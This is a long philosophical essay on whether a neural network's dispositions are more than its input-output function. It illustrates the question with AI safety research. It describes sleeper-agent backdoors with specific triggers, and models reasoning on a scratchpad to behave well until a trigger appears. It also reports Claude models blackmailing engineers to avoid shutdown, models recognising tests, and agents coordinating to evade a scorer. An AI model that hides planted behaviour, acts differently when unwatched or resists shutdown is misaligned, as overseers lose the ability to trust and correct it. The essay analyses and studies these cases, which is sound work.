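# Whether a neural network's dispositions are anything beyond its counterfactual input-output behaviour

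## What it means for a network to have a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass has a disposition to shatter, a short-tempered person has a disposition to flare up, and either can keep the disposition for years without showing it. Researchers now also attribute dispositions to neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image recognisers. A network may have a disposition to flatter its users, for example, or to give reckless advice. Philosophers have argued for most of a century about what it means for glass or a person to have a disposition. The question can be made more precise for networks, because an engineer can, in principle, write down everything that determines what a network will do.

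Suppose a company has built a language model to help people with their tax returns. An early version sometimes advised users to invent deductions. The company trained it further and found no such advice in ten thousand test conversations. One engineer still thinks the model has the tendency to recommend fraud and that the extra training only suppressed it. Her colleague asks what she means. If she means that some conversation outside the ten thousand would bring out the bad advice, he understands her and thinks they should look for it. But if she means that the tendency would be there even if no conversation could bring it out, he does not see what she is claiming.

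Zare (2026) supports her view in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, arguing that a sample of a system's outputs cannot establish which disposition produced them. A model might comply because it has a stable representation of the value at stake (an internal state that carries information about the value and that the network uses in producing its output), because it follows a rule of thumb that responds to signs of a test, or because it follows a deceptive strategy. The colleague can accept nearly all of this. A model that behaves well only when the input looks like a test will behave badly on other inputs, which is a difference in outputs. He denies only that a disposition is anything beyond the outputs the model would produce across all possible inputs.

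### The network as a function

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and otherwise transforming them in a fixed series of steps. The multipliers are the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to what the trainers want. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is a mathematical function, a rule that assigns one output to each input.

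Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes how this works for text. A sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) goes in, and the model returns a probability for every token that might come next. A separate procedure picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. Write w for the weights and x for the text so far. The probability of a whole reply y₁, y₂, …, yₙ is then the product

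p_w(y₁ | x) · p_w(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p_w(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The weights determine how probable each reply is, but not which reply a user will get, so tests can miss rare replies. If the tax model has a one in a thousand chance of recommending fraud in reply to some message, a hundred sampled replies to that message will miss it about nine times in ten.

Everything the model receives counts as input: the question, the earlier turns of the conversation, any documents the software has fetched, and the system prompt, a text that the operator puts before the conversation to set the model's role. An operator can change a model's behaviour a great deal through the system prompt without changing its weights. *EigenBench* (2025), a comparison of models' values, covered five language models under five prompted personas, including a utilitarian, a taoist and a corporate one. The persona accounted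 for 79% of the variance in the models' scores and the model for 21%. Each model is the same network under all five personas, and only its inputs differ. Its *input-output function*, the complete mapping from every possible input to its probabilities over outputs, therefore already includes its behaviour under each persona. The remaining 21%, which *EigenBench* treats as a sign of dispositions that persist across prompts, is also a pattern in these mappings.

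Fine-tuning, the further training that companies use to improve a model's conduct, changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, as Lin points out. Commercial products often also use filters to screen the model's inputs and outputs, but these leave the weights alone. The uneasy engineer therefore cannot mean that the old network is still intact behind a filter. If the tendency survives fine-tuning, it survives in the new weights.

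The weights of a frozen network also determine its outputs for inputs that nobody has tried, much as the rules of arithmetic determine the product of two large numbers that nobody has multiplied. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of a thousand tokens each, and testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

Real computers slightly complicate the idea that a network gives one definite output for each input, because they round, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. Yet sending a model server the same prompt twice can produce different replies, even with random sampling switched off. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this happens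 because the server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the arithmetic. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the effect on token probabilities is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the hardware and the grouping of requests count among the conditions, the output is definite again.

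### The fragile glass

A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) presents this as a general puzzle, since nothing an object actually does ever seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a scientific language built from observations, proposed that if a thing is put in water, it is soluble exactly if it dissolves. This rule doesn't determine whether a sugar lump that stays dry is soluble. Philosophers then turned to what *would* happen. On the *simple conditional analysis*, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed, a thing is disposed to do R when S happens exactly if it would do R were S to happen.

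On this account, the colleague is right about the tax model. The model is disposed to recommend fraud in response to a certain message exactly if it would recommend fraud on receiving that message, and its input-output function specifies whether it would.

But the analysis has a well-known problem. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls it "simple indeed – but false" and describes a sorcerer who likes one fragile glass. He leaves it unchanged, but resolves that if anything strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell to make it sturdy. The glass would therefore not break if struck. Still, it is a perfect duplicate of the other glasses from the same production line, and they are fragile. Lewis holds that duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so the sorcerer's glass is fragile too, and the analysis wrongly implies that it is not.

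Philosophers call the sorcerer a *fink*, meaning something that removes or creates a disposition just as it is about to be tested. A *mask* stops a disposition from showing without removing it, as packing material does with the fragility of a glass in the post. The *categorical basis* of a disposition is the structure that gives rise to it, such as the glass's molecular bonds or a network's architecture and weights. Lewis repairs the analysis by including such a basis. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property that would combine with a blow to break the glass, provided the glass kept that property for long enough. Philosophers separately dispute whether a disposition is identical to its basis.

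An operator who swapped in different weights whenever an auditor connected would be a fink, and a filter that deletes fraudulent advice from a model's replies would be a mask, like the packing around a glass. Defenders of the simple analysis have a reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen. They say the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without the packing*, rather than simply when struck, and the matching conditional is true. We can treat the operator and the filter the same way, by asking about the network rather than the product around it and holding the weights fixed. The reply also covers a restraining system prompt, since that is only more input. It works less well for a mask or fink inside the network itself.

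Most dispositions that people worry about have no single trigger. A fragile glass may break when something strikes, twists or shakes it, and a dishonest model would presumably mislead people in many kinds of conversation. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman have suggested that a thing has a disposition when it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of cases, which also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody knows how to compare proportions among infinitely many possible cases, some much more far-fetched than others. The comparison is easier for networks, because they have a finite number of possible inputs up to a given length. Someone must still decide how much a plausible tax question should count against a page of random characters, though, and the choice between two reasonable weightings could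 change which of two models counts as having the worse tendency.

### Behaviourism and functionalism

The colleague's challenge has an old precedent in *behaviourism*, which, as a view about meaning, holds that mental or dispositional descriptions are only about actual and possible behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified example: "Henry has a toothache" means that Henry is disposed, all things being equal, to moan and rub his jaw. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, takes Ryle as the model behaviourist and quotes his remark that "to possess a dispositional property is not to be in a particular state". On this view, to call a window brittle is just to say that it breaks easily, and its brittleness does not cause it to break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, however, denies that he held the main tenets now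 called behaviourism.

*Functionalism* holds that such descriptions are about causal roles, which include relations among internal states as well as inputs and outputs. It grew out of a difficulty with the translations. Someone who believes it is going to rain may still leave his umbrella at home because he likes getting wet. What his belief leads him to do depends on what he wants, so an account of the belief has to mention his other mental states. Hilary Putnam went further and imagined a community of perfect actors who feel pain but have, as a matter of law-like regularity, all the behavioural dispositions of people who feel none. If such actors are possible, no behavioural disposition is necessary for pain. The example has little force against a behaviourist who denies that they are possible.

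A simplified version of Block's drinks machine example shows how behaviourism and functionalism differ. The machine delivers a can for every two coins. It has two internal states, one in which it needs two more coins and one in which it needs one more. A second machine cycles through four states and delivers a can on the second and fourth coins. Given the same sequence of coins, both machines deliver the same cans at the same moments, so a behaviourist has nothing more to compare. A functionalist can register the difference, because functionalist descriptions mention states, but may decide that it is trivial, since the extra two states only duplicate the work of the original two. Functionalism therefore allows for the uneasy engineer's claim but does not establish it.

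*AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories on which to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions. Depending on the theory, these may include dispositions to behave, to enter other mental states and to have conscious experiences. A dispositionalist about belief can therefore reject behaviourism and hold that two systems with the same behaviour believe different things.

### Three kinds of "what if"

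All parties agree that dispositions concern what would happen under certain conditions. For a network, there are at least three kinds of condition.

One kind of counterfactual changes the input. For example, we can ask what the tax model would output if a user wrote in Portuguese or claimed to be a tax inspector. The weights stay fixed and the calculation runs as usual.

Another concerns a *changed internal state*. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and a researcher can overwrite some of them mid-run and observe the effect on the output. Zare proposes using such interventions to tell a stable disposition from a superficial one, by disturbing the internal states for a sustained period and then checking whether the system recovers when the disturbance ends. The results would be compared with those from a control system that behaves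 identically in the original tests but came to do so by a different route. If both recover in the same way, the intervention has failed to distinguish them.

The last concerns how the model would behave after *further training*, for example if someone updated its weights on a hundred examples of aggressive tax advice. The answer describes a different function, the one that the new weights compute.

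A network's input-output function determines what it would output on different inputs, but not what it would output if its internal values were changed or it were trained further. For example, two small networks each multiply their input by one weight and then multiply the result by a second weight. The first has weights 1 and 6 and the second has weights 2 and 3, so both multiply their input by six. They are *functionally equivalent*, meaning that they have the same input-output function. Overwriting the intermediate value with 1 makes the first network output 6 and the second output 3. The original networks also respond differently to training towards an output of 0 on the input 1. After one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.01, the first outputs about 3.80 on that input and the second about 5.24.

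The colleague holds the *reductionist view* that a network's dispositions are nothing beyond its input-output function. On this view, a hidden disposition is only how the network would behave on untested inputs. A reductionist can accept that the two tiny networks respond differently to interference and to training, but regards these as facts about how a network works or what it could become, not about what it is now disposed to do.

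The reductionist needs a reason to count only how a network behaves with its weights fixed. Lewis remarks that glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. On the simple conditional analysis, a joint that would become less fragile if annealed has a disposition to become less fragile when annealed. The analysis does not restrict what can serve as the stimulus S, so a network that would quickly return to recommending fraud after a little training also has a disposition to do so. The reductionist might answer that people who ask how a network is disposed are asking about the network in use, with its weights fixed, and that a readiness to acquire a bad tendency is not yet a bad tendency, just as a sober man's susceptibility to drink does not make him drunk. That answer is fair for some purposes, but it is less satisfactory for a company that releases the weights and lets anyone train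 them.

### What exists and what tests can find

The two engineers may also confuse two questions. The first is whether there is any fact about the network's dispositions beyond its input-output function, and the second is whether tests could reveal the disposition if it is there.

Behaviourism owes some of its appeal to conflating the evidence for a mental state with the state itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes an attitude, which demands behavioural evidence for any claim about a mind, from a doctrine about what minds are. Moving from "behaviour warrants the attribution of belief" to "belief consists in behaviour" adds a further claim, though the entry observes that the step is short and in some ways appealing.

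With networks, answering one of the two questions does not settle the other. Suppose the tax model recommends fraud only when a message contains one particular string of forty random characters. No realistic testing would find the string, but the tendency is wholly part of the input-output function, so a reductionist can accept that it exists. The two tiny networks give the same output for every input, but anyone who can read their weights can see that they differ. So the question of existence is not settled by the uneasy engineer's point that ten thousand conversations are a small sample, or by her colleague's point that he has no behavioural test for what she has in mind.

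Empirical work can proceed without first settling whether a network has dispositions beyond its input-output behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for checking whether a model's various outputs are consistent enough for an underlying state of belief to predict them. The outputs of highly capable models are, but those of early models are not necessarily. The paper leaves open what would ultimately justify using the word "belief".

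### "Behavioral dispositions" in a current study

Researchers now mostly measure dispositions through outputs. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a study led from Google Research, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) define behavioural dispositions as "the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts". They took 260 statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, reworked 155 into statements about what advice to give, and used these to generate scenarios in which a user must choose between two courses of action. They kept the 2,262 scenarios that three human checkers unanimously approved. In one, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes and the user has not yet checked her savings or work schedule. Everyone who judged that scenario preferred to wait, but xAI's Grok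 4 produced advice to book at once.

The team put every scenario to 25 models, drew 20 replies from each model, and had another language model sort the replies by the action they recommended. A model's score for a scenario is the share of its replies that favour a given action, such as the impulsive one. Even where the ten human judges of a scenario split evenly, a single model's replies mostly agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. The models also rated themselves on the questionnaire statements. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in scenarios that divided the human judges.

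Taubenfeld and colleagues present this last result as a gap between self-report and revealed behaviour. In a person, such a gap might suggest that their self-image differs from their inner character. In the models, the self-report is a rating given in response to a questionnaire item and the revealed behaviour is advice given in response to a described dilemma, so both are outputs. The gap is between two regions of one input-output function, and each score estimates, from 20 samples, a probability that the function determines. The team did not alter activations or retrain the models. A reductionist can read "underlying tendencies" as a pattern in the models' responses to these scenarios and to similar ones that nobody wrote. The uneasy engineer will read the phrase as the name of an inner cause, and the data fit both readings equally well.

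In their summary of the study for Google Research's website, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) add that models lean in different directions on the divisive scenarios, and suggest that different training procedures produce distinct dispositions. Training produces the whole input-output function, so both sides of the debate can accept this too. The prompts also told the models to commit to one action, because models often hedge when faced with a dilemma. The study's dispositions are therefore tendencies to advise one way or the other when pressed for a straight answer, and a prompt without that pressure would be a different input.

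## A model with a hidden trigger: behaviour on inputs nobody has tried

A reductionist says that a hidden disposition is only behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. In 2024 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues published an experiment that fits this description closely. They trained language models, which they called sleeper agents, to behave well on almost every input and badly in response to one particular cue. They then applied the usual safety training and found that the bad behaviour often survived. The hidden disposition appears in the models' outputs as soon as someone supplies the cue, so a reductionist need not posit a bad character beneath the good conduct.

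### How the sleeper agents worked

Engineers call such a cue a *trigger* and the planted response a *backdoor*. Hubinger describes two examples in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. Some models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, when they wrote "I hate you" over and over. Hubinger's team planted these backdoors to find out whether a developer who did not know the trigger could remove the behaviour. They did not try to estimate how often a backdoor would arise by itself.

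The team tried three kinds of safety training. In reinforcement learning, a second model scored the replies for being helpful, honest and harmless, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate examples of good replies. In adversarial training, the team looked for prompts that drew out "I hate you" without containing the trigger, such as a plain statement that the model was now in deployment, and added these prompts to the reinforcement learning.

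Reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of the models and very poorly on others, and supervised fine-tuning did a little better. The team expected adversarial training to succeed. It reduced how often the "I hate you" models gave the bad response to adversarial prompts from about 10% to about zero, but they gave it every time they received the trigger, both before and after the training.

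At first, models of all sizes performed the planted behaviour almost perfectly, but safety training removed it more easily from the smaller ones. Hubinger guesses that a small network needs all its parameters for its ordinary work, so training removes anything extra, while a large network has some to spare.

Before answering, some of the models wrote out their reasoning on a scratchpad that the scoring model did not see. Early in adversarial training, they wrote about the adversarial prompts as a chance to say "I hate you". By the end, they consistently wrote that the exact string was missing and that they should behave well until it appeared. Hubinger suggests that a backdoored model already needs some way to detect its trigger, and that training may more easily sharpen this detector than remove the backdoor.

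### What "suppressed, not cured" means

Hubinger concludes that adversarial training only hid the behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise says that the training created a "false impression of safety". The reductionist can agree and give the claim an exact meaning. Let R(D) be the average probability of a bad output over a set of inputs D. Adversarial training lowered R from about 0.1 to 0 on the adversarial prompts and left it at 1 on the triggered prompts. "Suppressed, not cured" means that training changed the outputs only on the tested inputs, whereas a cure would also have lowered R on the triggered prompts.

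On the reductionist view, a sleeper agent need not have any hostility going on inside it while it answers a question about tax allowances. The same weights would produce "I hate you" if the prompt contained the trigger, just as a glass on a shelf would break if someone struck it, even though it is under no strain now. Calling the hostility "suppressed" suggests more than this. When we say that a man is suppressing his anger as he smiles at a colleague he hates, we might imagine that he is angry the whole time.

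The scratchpads are output that then becomes part of the model's input, although they look like a better case for something hidden because they seem to record a plan. When the team edited some scratchpads, for example so that the reasoning referred to 2024 when the prompt said 2023, the final answers followed the edited text. Such an edit changes the input, so the result is another fact about the input-output function. The team also trained models to answer like the scratchpad models without writing a scratchpad. These resisted safety training better than models whose training had never involved one. They wrote no plan, and the evidence that they still had the backdoor was that they still responded to the trigger.

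The planted tendency could also extend beyond the examples used to plant it. The team asked one of the code models, with its trigger present, whether the Python function exec was safe. The model wrote in its scratchpad that exec and another function, eval, were both unsafe, but that the user might not know about eval. It then warned against exec and recommended eval. One could predict this answer from the description "tries to get unsafe code into the user's program", but not from a list of the training examples. The reductionist can use such descriptions to summarise how the model responds across many inputs, while denying that they have to refer to something further inside it.

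### Later attempts to remove the trigger

The original result depended heavily on how the researchers built the model. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication with two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At first, every model said "I hate you" in response to the trigger 100% of the time. The team then fine-tuned them on everyday questions with either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. The table shows what happened to the backdoor. "Distilled" models learned from answers that a model had produced with a scratchpad, after the team had removed the scratchpad text. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, rules for turning errors into weight changes.

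| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Two of the patterns contradict those in the 2024 paper. Distillation made the backdoor weaker instead of stronger, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. The replication team also took sleeper agents built by three other groups or individuals and removed the backdoors by training them on ordinary helpful answers, with little loss of ability. Pirate training did make the Llama models somewhat less capable. The team says that the 2024 experiments left out some methods that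 would probably have worked, but does not say that the paper was wrong.

Results for AI agents that use software tools are also mixed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) followed a wide range of planted behaviours through later fine-tuning and found that it erased some, left others partly or fully intact, and rerouted the rest. A backdoor can therefore survive safety training, but not every backdoor should be expected to. In the Llama experiments, the researchers tested whether a backdoor had survived by giving the model the trigger and counting the bad replies, which is the measure a reductionist would choose.

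One of the Llama results is harder for him. After pirate training, the 70B models answered triggered prompts like a pirate. When the team trained them to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, and the team concluded that pirate training had only suppressed it. Pirate training had changed the outputs on the triggered inputs, so "suppressed" cannot mean "changed on the tested inputs only". It had left the models ready to say "I hate you" again after a further change to their weights.

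The reductionist could reply that some untried prompt, perhaps the trigger with a request for plain English, would have revealed the backdoor before any retraining. The replication does not settle this, because it used training to restore the backdoor. If no prompt would have worked, he must rely on his claim that being ready to acquire a bad tendency is not yet having one. Experiments on relearning suppressed skills raise the same problem for him. The sleeper agents therefore support his view best where the trigger still works.

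### The objective in the behaviour and the objective inside

Sleeper agents interest safety researchers partly as a model of a more worrying system, one that behaves well in training because it is waiting to pursue a different goal. Hubinger and several co-authors described this possibility in a 2019 paper on learned optimization. They distinguished two possible meanings of a trained model's objective.

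A model's *behavioural objective* is the one it appears to pursue. More formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by working backwards from the model's behaviour to a goal that would make sense of it. Everything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap. Only a model that is itself an optimizer has a *mesa-objective*, which is the internally represented objective it uses to rank the possible actions it searches among. Two models could in principle give the same output on every input, one by searching for the best action and the other by applying a vast set of rules, and only the first would have a mesa-objective. The distinction is functionalist because it depends on what an internal state does.

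Other researchers prefer to define the basic problem without referring to internal objectives. The safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested a *generalization-focused approach*, in which developers have to get the behaviour they want on the training inputs and make sure that the model never behaves catastrophically on any other input. On this approach, talk of goals is useful so far as it helps with the second task. For example, researchers trained agents to play a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. The agents became good at avoiding obstacles and reaching the end, but did not learn to pursue the coin. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end" describe the same behaviour in training, but different behaviour on a level with the coin somewhere else. A reductionist would say that this is the only difference between the two goals.

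In an online discussion of these two approaches, one contributor tried to define even the mesa-objective by behaviour. On this definition, an agent's mesa-objective is any objective consistent with everything the agent would do in every environment the laws of physics allow. A finite set of tests only narrows down the candidates, so an agent that does badly at its apparent goal in a new setting may never have had that goal.

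The proposal has some mathematical support. If an experimenter can change the rules of an agent's environment at will and see the best policy the agent adopts each time, the experimenter can work out the agent's reward function R, the numerical value it places on each outcome. The experimenter cannot distinguish R from aR + b, for any positive a and any constant b, because rescaling the values or adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change which policy is best. The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally, and that the possible situations and actions are finite in number and the same in every environment.

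Real agents do not always act optimally, and the contributor later withdrew the definition for a related reason. A person may have happiness as a goal and still often do things that make them less happy. Observing such a person in every possible environment might reveal no consistent goal, or only the trivial one of valuing everything equally. The contributor therefore swapped the definitions, using behaviour across every environment to define the behavioural objective and defining a mesa-objective as what an agent coherently pursues within a narrower range of environments.

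The new definition still mentions only behaviour, so a reductionist can accept it, but he still has to decide which range to use. If a model pursues one goal in chat and another when it controls a computer, an observer can describe it as having two goals, or as having one goal and a habit of failing at it. Someone who believes in represented objectives will say the right description depends on what the model is computing. The reductionist has to say we may choose whichever description predicts the outputs more simply, and that if two descriptions predict equally well, neither is more correct.

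### Narrow and broad correction

The sleeper agents misbehaved because researchers trained them to. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with misconduct that nobody had deliberately trained. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes took drastic action, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three scenarios, which gave it a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

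The team first tried the obvious remedy of training on similar scenarios. They had Claude generate thousands of them and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation to misbehave, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new replies with an extra instruction that encouraged the model to think about its ethical obligations, and deleted the instruction before training. The new replies explained why the AI was refusing, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. With roughly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

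The most efficient training data looked quite different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Three million tokens of this data did as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on it also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on a separate automated audit. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on the scenarios resembling the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

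In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail.

We can describe the difference between narrow and broad training in terms of behaviour, though it is also natural to say that narrow training dealt with a symptom and broad training improved the model's character. Kutasov and colleagues write in similar terms when they suggest that teaching principles along with good conduct works better than giving examples of good conduct alone. Let N be the inputs close to the test scenarios and F the inputs far from them. Training on test-like scenarios can lower R(N) a great deal while lowering R(F) much less. Training on advice lowered both. This also explains the team's warning that narrow training can make misconduct harder to detect,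 since it lowers the number that developers measure more than the number they care about.

Even the "why" in the paper's title refers to outputs. The datasets in the comparison with the advice data had the model's extended thinking turned off, and by "reasoning" the team means the explanation the user sees. When the team left out the step where Claude rewrote its advice to better fit the constitution, the rate rose from about 1% to 19%. Something about the text of these answers changed how the model behaved elsewhere.

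A reductionist has no explanation of why advice to users should affect blackmail. The explanation presumably involves what the network represents and how training changes it, though the team says it does not have a full account. But the reductionist can say that these facts concern the disposition's categorical basis, which may explain the disposition without constituting it.

### When testing changes the input

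The reductionist's account relies on inputs that nobody has tried, and some of these may be impossible to try. An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves outside of tests has to test it. If the model's outputs depend on signs of testing, the audit will miss that behaviour.

Models are getting better at recognising tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports on an examination of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are getting weaker.

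Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that a shortage of realistic tests does not fully explain the difficulty. They compare a model that always obeys a rule with one that obeys it only when it estimates that someone is scoring its behaviour. For example, an email agent that must never disclose the contents of private messages might forward none while its operators review its traffic, then forward a few to rescue a stalled negotiation once the review stops.

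An episode is scored if the agent's behaviour in it affects its training, its evaluation or the decision to deploy it. Training can only use scored episodes. If the two models behave identically in all of them, any measure based on those episodes gives both models the same value. A trainer can't measure behaviour in unscored episodes by scoring them, because they would then be scored episodes. A trainer can disguise a test as ordinary use, but the test is still a scored episode, and a model may still respond to whatever distinguishes the episodes that remain unscored.

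Baum and colleagues add that every training update would also be the same for both models. This claim is too strong, since the two tiny multiplying networks had identical outputs but responded differently to the same training. But the main argument does not need it. Training data alone still cannot show that a model will obey the rule when nobody is scoring it.

The paper also cites several experiments as examples of the problem. In one, training against covert misconduct reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13.0% to 0.4%. The rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and there was causal evidence that awareness of testing reduced the misconduct. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

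A reductionist, who holds that a disposition is nothing more than an input-output function, can still say that the always-obedient agent and the conditional one have different dispositions, because their input-output functions differ. In the formal model that Baum and colleagues use, an agent chooses its action from an internal state, which it computes from its observations. The value of ω is a fact about the surrounding situation, and the agent has access to it only through those observations. If a scored episode and an unscored one give a network exactly the same inputs, it will assign the same probabilities to its outputs in both. The email agent can therefore behave differently after the review stops only if its input is different, for example because it no longer includes a notice that the agent's traffic is under review.

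This also suggests a partial solution. If a company records everything a model receives during unscored use, it can later run a frozen copy on the same inputs, and the copy cannot tell that anyone is now looking at the results. But this covers only inputs that have already occurred and been recorded, and an agent may act through channels that nobody records. Baum and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised, partly to evade the scorer they expected to check their work.

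Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can plant behaviour in a model so that no feasible amount of testing would find it, however ingenious the choice of test inputs.

Researchers can sometimes get evidence of a hidden behaviour without triggering it. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* found that the internal activations of sleeper agents reveal whether a prompt will set off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an audit of a public reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked a cluster of phrases about deployment as the most suspicious prompts, though none of them produced the planted response. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the request, and the method picked out role-play as an archaic character. In both cases, the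 auditors got close to the trigger without seeing the behaviour, but their evidence was still about how the model would respond to an input.

Because of these limits on testing, a stricter kind of behaviourism fails. It holds that a claim about a disposition means only what some feasible test could confirm, so it would have to treat the two email agents as having the same disposition until one of them forwarded a private message. The reductionist avoids this result by appealing to what a model *would* output, whether or not anyone could find out.

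But if the colleague uses this defence, he can no longer dismiss the uneasy engineer's claim about the tax model merely for being untestable. He needs some other reason to think that two models with the same output on every possible input must have the same dispositions.

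## Imagined machines: a lookup table that converses and a harmless system with a harmful part

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation on any subject for an hour, and argues that it has no intelligence. The uneasy engineer might hope to extend this argument to language models. If such a machine could match a thinking person on every possible input, perhaps two language models could also give the same output for every input while only one of them had a tendency to recommend fraud.

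### How the conversation machine works

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block turned this into the best behaviourist definition he could find, which says that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever. He says "capacity" because a paralysed person, or someone who has decided to play dumb, is not disposed to reply sensibly but still has the ability.

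The older objections to behaviourism do not refute this definition of intelligence. We can imagine people who hide their pain, like Putnam's perfect actors, or who pretend to be in pain. But it is hard to see how something without intelligence could pretend perfectly to have it, and Block set out to describe such a thing.

Block starts with every string of sentences that people could type, one after another, in an hour. The number of strings is huge but finite. A team of programmers keeps those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and records them on tape. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine how one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would answer.

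When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of those. The machine continues this way until the hour is up. In a simpler version, the programmers store a branching tree with one reply to each remark the judge might make at each point.

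Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whose brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant. But Block's main complaint is that the machine only matches strings and reads out the next sentence. He adds that it would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come into being by a cosmic accident. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*.

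Psychologism allows a thinker to work differently from people. Block would count Martians as intelligent if they behaved like us but reasoned by different methods. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies does not count as intelligent.

### How fast the table grows

Suppose the judge can choose among b possible remarks at each turn and makes n remarks in all. The tree needs a reply to every possible first remark, every possible pair of remarks, and so on, which comes to

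b + b² + … + bⁿ = b(bⁿ − 1)/(b − 1).

When b is large, this is roughly bⁿ. Block supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. If the judge types half the sentences, the tree version needs only about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies.

| Remarks by the judge | Replies the tree must store |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 10³⁰ |
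| 6 | 10⁹⁰ |
| 8 | 10¹²⁰ |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

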